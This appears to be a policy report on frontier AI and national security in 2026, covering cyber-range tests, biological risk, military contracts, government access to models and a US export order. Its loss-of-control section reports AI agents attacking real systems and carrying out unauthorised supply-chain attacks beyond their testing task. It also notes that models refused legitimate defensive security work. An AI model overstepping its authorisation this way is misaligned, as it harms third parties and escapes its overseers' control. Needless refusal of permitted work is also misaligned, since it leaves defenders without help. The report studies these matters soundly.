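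AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range intended to last, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way through a carefully secured company network. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path. The testers gave the models a goal and no other guidance.

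AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved the cyber range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, at costs of $429 and $168. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models did their own research during the runs, forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

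*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The testers switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models better access at the start than it intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. However, it also lacked the careless users and forgotten old machines that help real attackers, and AISI thinks the models could have done better with bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide.

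The absence of defenders probably matters most. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at several kinds of attack but hardly any better at evading detection, where it succeeded in 52% of tasks and Sol in 51%. An alert security team may still have time to remove a model that breaks in during a 15-hour run, but many hospitals and local councils have no such team at night.

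*OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra in "Critical", its highest risk category for hacking. OpenAI applies that rating if a model can, without human help, build exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating for both models. Those results are mainly relevant to the second criterion, because tests on a single simulated network are weak evidence about "many" real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no success against fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's router error may explain some of the difference in their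 findings.

Ordinary customers get a more restricted model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts could still succeed. If each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give an attacker better than even odds. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can close an account after the first few, so refusals work best together with monitoring. Neither refusals nor monitoring would prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model or a competitor's open-weight model.

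### What attackers have done so far

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates in the three months since the warning, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

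Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in the same month that this would change, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, while a defender also has to get permission. Few hospitals, for example, would let an AI agent alter the systems that run their wards without a person checking each change. His argument is compatible with the view of Carlini and colleagues, who expect defenders to gain more in the long run but think the transition may be "tumultuous". Fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash, also raised fears of helping attackers before they became a standard tool of defence.

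On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC expected many more incidents, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation of newly found flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and combined security-testing software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The testing software was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

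These attacks are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models. They show that AI makes ordinary attacks cheaper and faster. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts this, and also predicts little change in what hostile groups want. The danger from the strongest models is still mostly a forecast. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that their calculation of risk had changed.

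### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments fear that a model could give a small group the skills of a state weapons programme. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. A patient expert adviser might have helped the cult, and a frontier model could provide similar help.

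Testers cannot measure how much a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons as directly as they can measure hacking, because it would be unethical to let volunteers make a weapon. Instead, they use harmless substitutes or ask people to write plans. By December 2025, AISI had examined more than 30 frontier systems in areas including chemistry, biology and hacking. It found that novices with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus in a laboratory as novices with only the internet.

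Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. In a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting related but safe laboratory work. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models it used are now well over a year old. It is still a better guide than tests of written plans to how much a novice could do with a model of that time, because it measured laboratory work.

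Developers have taken precautions without proof that their models make an attack possible. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. The protections have improved. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

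Specialised biological models such as ESM3 need a different remedy because many are free to download. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this works well on open-weight protein models and has little effect on their other abilities, but that someone may be able to undo it by training the model further. Keeping such a model private might not be enough either, if an AI coding agent could rebuild it from the published paper. AISI has been testing whether this is possible.

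There is less public evidence on chemical weapons alone. Developers usually assess them together with biological weapons, which worry them more because a pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released.

### Military and intelligence use

Armed forces and spy agencies collect far more text, images and intercepted speech than their staff can review. A frontier model can translate and summarise this material, compare reports and draft plans. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

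That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers had not foreseen. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons alone. The Pentagon said it had no intention of doing either. It objected to a supplier having a say in lawful military operations, and officials worried about a company withdrawing its product during one.

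Both sides had a reasonable point. Elected governments, not companies, normally decide how an army fights. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old or secret, and a manufacturer may know better than its customer when a product is likely to fail.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as essential and the second as a danger. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. On the same day, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for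 all lawful purposes and said its contract also ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures against it, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. By July, officials were reportedly approving which organisations could use Anthropic's restricted models. A government can evidently regard the same company as both a security risk and a security asset, because only a few companies make models this capable.

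### Loss of control

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 mentioned possible "unintended issues of control". In 2026 AISI, a government institute, reported an incident of this kind. On 28 July it was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, about 8%, agents acted on the live internet against real people and organisations without authorisation. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributed most of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

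The testers had given a hacking task to agents in configurations that ordinary customers cannot buy, and AISI asked readers to interpret the results cautiously. The agents were pursuing the assigned goal by means nobody had approved, and nothing suggests that they were trying to gain freedom or power. AISI nevertheless called this precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, and later tightened the security of its test environment.

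There were other cases. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. Also in September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks involve tampering with software that other people rely on.

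Officials who use "loss of control" in this practical sense mean that an agent exceeds its instructions while people can still shut it down. These incidents are only weak evidence for the older fear of a system that people cannot shut down at all. But they raise a more immediate problem between states, because if one country's agent breaks into another's power company during an exercise, the victim has no quick way of knowing that nobody ordered the break-in.

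### Whether a lead could bring lasting power

Some strategists go further and argue that the country with the best AI could gain lasting power over all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The best-known recent treatment is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

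The claim depends on four premises: one country gets a large lead, the lead lasts, it turns into military or economic power, and rivals can't offset that power by other means. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the claim about a 6% chance. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. People who disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore reasonably disagree a great deal about the claim.

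Today's leads in frontier AI are only a few months long, but even that can matter on a hard task. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating only about ten weeks after its limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newer model always succeeded on Zero Energy, where the older one had always failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect much larger gaps if AI takes over AI research. If thousands of copies of a model did that research ten times as fast as people do now, they would make a decade of progress in a year, and a rival six months behind would be five years behind by today's standards. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow this considerably.

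The evidence is mostly against the claim that a lead in frontier AI lasts. AISI found that open models were catching up faster in 2026 than in 2025. Rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, hire its developers, read published research or steal the weights. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it lost that monopoly partly because of spying. A company that kept its best model entirely secret and used it only for research would be harder to catch up with, but it would also give up the revenue that pays for the chips.

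Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus mostly on how a lead in AI turns into power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Like Ding, they expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, and they expect institutions to limit what it may do without human approval. Armies are slow to buy equipment and train soldiers, and a country with a model's design for a better missile still needs factories to build it.

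Cyberattack is an exception, because software can attack other software immediately. But hacking alone seldom wins wars. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but still failed to take Kyiv. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe more drastic possibilities, such as AI that helps one state locate every enemy submarine and so removes the enemy's ability to answer a nuclear attack. That would also require sensors across the oceans and weapons ready to use, and rivals would see them being built.

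Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that automatic detection of flaws tends to favour defenders. The record repairs of 2026 support this so far. Zero Energy is evidence against it, because the models got into the network despite its careful design, although nobody was defending it at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would respond to a state's attempt to build superintelligence by sabotaging the project before it succeeded, first by hacking the computers that train the model and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. In its view, every great power knows this, so none can safely make a bid for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It advises states to deter such bids, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and compete in ordinary ways, for example by making chips at home.

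Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state may not be able to tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. It could then strike too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. This is a serious difficulty because an enemy can see a missile silo from space but not what a data centre is computing. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that even if sabotage proved unreliable, a state losing the race would still have nuclear weapons, so the leader would have to neutralise those too before its advantage was decisive.

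Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the paper about remedies. They think that restricting AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few points of failure, and they prefer to strengthen society's defences. The 2026 evidence suggests that governments need some restriction as well as stronger defences. Restricting access for a few months helps only if defenders use the time for repairs, which go faster if they get the model first.

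The disagreement narrowed in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had forecast superintelligence within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they still disagreed about whether it would. They also agreed that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad and that governments should watch for it. To do that, officials would have to know what companies' unreleased models can do, and most governments have no way of finding out.

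## What access to a frontier model means and what it is worth

A government can access a frontier model in several ways. Its staff might use the public version over the internet, its cyber agency might get a version that the public cannot buy, or its testers might examine the model before release. These arrangements differ in what they allow the government to do and in how easily someone else can end them.

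| Kind of access | What the holder can do | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through the company's servers | Send requests, within the safeguards | The company, or its government through the company | At once |
| Restricted release to chosen organisations | Send requests that the public version refuses | The company, or its government through the company | At once |
| Pre-release access for evaluators | Test the model, often without safeguards | The developer | At once, though evaluators keep what they have learned |
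| Hosting inside a country | Usually the same as ordinary use, with data and machines at home | The company, the local operator or either government | At once if the company can switch the model off remotely; otherwise over months, as updates stop |
| Possession of the weights | Run, copy and retrain the model, and remove its safeguards | Nobody | Never, though new versions may not come |

### Use and testing on the company's terms

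A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a foreign ministry's access as easily as a criminal's. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models.

Customers can also lose access to a model without any dispute. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its older hacking models, from its programming interface on 1 February 2027, and has told customers to move to a newer one. Most will welcome the upgrade, but a hospital that spent months checking a system built on one model has to check it again when the model changes.

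Evaluators get access earlier than customers, but for a narrower purpose. They can find out what a model can do and warn their government, but they normally can't use it to repair the country's software. They also need time for testing. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its standard test involves about 1,000 runs. These could in theory be finished in a day, but the test takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. An evaluator who gets a model three days before release can therefore do little more than a quick check.

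### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 as a restricted release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

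Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Many partners supply software to other organisations, so a country can benefit without having a partner of its own. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a bank in Kenya gets the repair too. But the bank can't use Mythos to search for flaws in the payment software it wrote itself. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools eventually.

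Security teams and life scientists can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, and those who pass pay the same price as users of the public model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. A country whose organisations can use only Fable therefore loses very little in most work, and loses most in hacking and some biology, where Fable's safeguards apply.

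OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Mythos, but with access still carefully restricted. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had found that frontier models refused legitimate security work. OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers that month. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for everyday defence, such as checking code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including building exploits.

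The tier makes a great difference to what a user can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced hacking requests that each model carried out in an internal test:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary use | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
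| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures mostly measure a model's willingness to do a task rather than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes too short. A defender who only wants to find and repair flaws may not need Red.

By late November 2026, OpenAI accepted applications for Red only from organisations, and its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, required separate approval. Governments have their own application form, but OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. Approved users can't share their access. For example, a national cyber agency could scan a hospital's systems with the hospital's permission but couldn't let hospital staff use the agency's account. American officials also influence which organisations get restricted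 models.

### Hosting inside a country

Governments increasingly want control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford University. American companies have responded by offering to run their models locally. OpenAI does this through its OpenAI for Countries programme. In September 2025, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector, with a launch planned for 2026. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, would run OpenAI's models in German data centres using Microsoft technology.

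Germany benefits from this because officials' questions and documents stay in the country, a German company handles them, and a cut undersea cable would not interrupt the service. But Germany does not get the model itself. OpenAI would still decide which version to supply, and the American government could order OpenAI or Microsoft to stop.

An AI company can leave all of a customer's data with the customer and still control the model. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. It is preparing a version in which the prompts and answers stay on the customer's own machines and an automated monitor checks them there, but Anthropic could still withdraw the model.

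How much control a government gains from hosting a model depends on whether the model can run without contacting the company's servers. If it can't, the company can stop it within minutes. If a complete copy runs on machines with no outside connection, the company can't easily switch it off, and the host government could try to seize it. But the government may be unable to read or change the weights if they are encrypted, and it can't produce the next version. Hosting mainly protects data unless the government has a copy that works offline and a contractual right to go on using it, so a government that wants protection against a cut-off should ask for both.

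### Holding the weights

A government that holds a model's weights can adapt the model to a local language and keep secret documents in-house, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But criminals who have the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model from Meta for less than $200 of computing.

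Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best models, so a government that wants the weights of a strong model has to settle for an open one that is less capable than the best closed models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but that it was still well behind the strongest closed American models.

### Measuring the frontier premium

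*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defines the "frontier premium" as the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The paper uses this premium and the speed of progress to sketch four futures for middle powers. The definition does not specify whether the gap is measured in months, ability or money, and these measures can give very different impressions of its size.

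A simple model converts months into ability. If followers lag by L months and a measured ability doubles every D months, the leaders are ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

The ability could be measured by METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled newcomer two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner. If the followers' best model has a two-hour horizon, a factor of 2.8 gives the leaders a horizon of about five hours and 40 minutes.

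Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. On METR's older task set, the estimate from 2023 was 165 days.

Estimates of the lag differ just as much. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the same gap on a single index can be read as a lag of four months or about twice that.

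The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a range of benchmarks, but AISI found it only five months behind on short hacking tasks.

The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, so the private figure is probably closer to what a user would notice on new work.

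All these estimates measure the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, not how long the open model will need to reach today's frontier. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached that score, the best closed model had reached 60. If the leading models have just improved by an unusually large amount, the lag can look short even though the gap in scores is large.

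| Lag | Doubling time | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, illustration | 4 months, illustration | 2.8 times |
| 4 months, Epoch AI's general index | 6.5 months, METR since 2019 | 1.5 times |
| 4 months, Epoch AI's general index | 4.3 months, METR since 2023 | 1.9 times |
| 4 months, Epoch AI's general index | 2.9 months, METR since 2024 | 2.6 times |
| 8 months, CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.9 months, METR since 2024 | 6.7 times |
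| 6 to 7 months, Epoch AI on hacking | 4.7 months, AISI on hacking | 2.4 to 2.8 times |

Estimates of the factor range from 1.5 to 6.7, and no single figure is correct for all purposes. The hacking estimate is the soundest because its lag and doubling time come from the same set of tasks, while the others combine a lag on one set of tests with a doubling time on another. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, a study by Lyptus Research found that the lag and the doubling time since 2024 were both 5.7 months, which makes the factor two.

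Errors in the time horizons matter less for the factor in the table, which compares two models, because an error that doubles both horizons cancels out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

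A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If ability at real work doubled only once a year, a four-month lag would leave the leaders only 1.26 times ahead.

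Newer estimates may not settle the matter. METR said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Work that an older model already does well

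A model two or three times as capable as another offers little extra value on a task that both can do. If a ministry wants to sort letters by subject and an open model already sorts nearly all of them correctly, a frontier model can improve the results only slightly, and it usually costs more.

AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In another pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures are based on advertised prices, and a government that runs an open model on its own machines has to pay for the hardware. Still, the frontier premium on these tasks is negative, because the better model costs more and achieves the same result.

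It is hard to know which tasks an older model does well. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A tax office therefore cannot judge from an average score whether a cheap model can handle its forms, and has to try the model on a sample of them first.

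### Attackers and defenders

In a contest, the value of a model depends on what the other side has. A bank's defences can become inadequate just because criminals get a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic both justify restricted release on these grounds. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to prepare before then.

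Even a short delay in getting access can leave a country more exposed to attack. Suppose a country's software contains 1,000 serious flaws that only a frontier model can find, and its programmers can repair 200 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, immediate access gives the country time to repair every flaw. If access comes two months late, it repairs only 800, and the attackers can use the other 200. In normal office work, the same delay would mean going without slightly better service for two months.

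Attackers do not always need a frontier model, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A frontier model helps against this kind of attack only if the defender can also deliver fixes faster.

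A follower can sometimes make up for a weaker model by spending more. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget multiplied the time horizon by 3.4, more than the factor of two that separated open and closed models in the same study. Open models are cheap enough to make this tempting. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But leaders can also buy more tokens, and extra spending doesn't always make up for a weaker model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's simulated network and then stalled.

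Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, thought this was overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are plausible, and which matters more depends on who is defending. A technology company with its own AI engineers can use an open model during an attack, while most hospitals would first have to find someone to run it.

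### Capabilities that competitors soon copy

If competitors copy a capability quickly, having it first is worth only what the holder gains in the meantime. Suppose a Danish drug company earns an extra $1 million a month because its frontier model screens compounds better than its rivals' models do. After four months, the rivals switch to an open model that is just as good. The company has earned an extra $4 million, but if it spent $3 million adapting its laboratory to the model, its net gain is $1 million. Some gains last longer, such as a patent filed in those four months, which could protect a drug for about 20 years.

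The company can also renew its lead by moving to each new frontier model as it comes out. It then stays about four months ahead for as long as the pattern holds, even though rivals copy every advance. A country that permanently lost access to the frontier would be in the rivals' position, always some months behind but not falling further behind each year.

This reassurance depends on open developers keeping up and continuing to publish their models, and they might do neither. Alibaba already offers some of its models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its servers, and American companies are trying to stop Chinese ones from training on their models' answers. If no new open models appeared for a year while the frontier doubled every 4.3 months, a four-month lag would become a 16-month lag, and the leaders' advantage would grow from 1.9 times to 13 times.

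The same reasoning gives a rough value for an offline copy of a frontier model. If the supplier stopped sending updates, the copy would remain better than any open model for about four months on Epoch AI's general measure, or six to seven months for hacking. A country relying on the copy would have that long to restore its access or move its systems to an open model.

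## The American order that cut off foreign users in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. The United States had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI model off the market, and no court ruled on whether it had the legal power to do so.

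### From release to restoration

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. One of Anthropic's customers later alleged in court that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026).

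In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore barred a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices, but not a French colleague with a green card.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because many people use a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that a sales platform or coding tool can automatically send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers lost access to the best model but could still use the rest of the service.

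Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards, so officials evidently trusted a list of known users more than safeguards that anyone in the world could test.

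Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The commitment on future models probably matters most, because it gives officials a say in products that did not exist when they issued the order.

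Anthropic made more detailed promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to work alongside government testers, provide a share of its computing power, and show officials its reports on attackers early.

Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export it. The company was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could regain access.

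### The limits on GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Accounts differ on how far the government compelled this limited release.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had requested the limits. It called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

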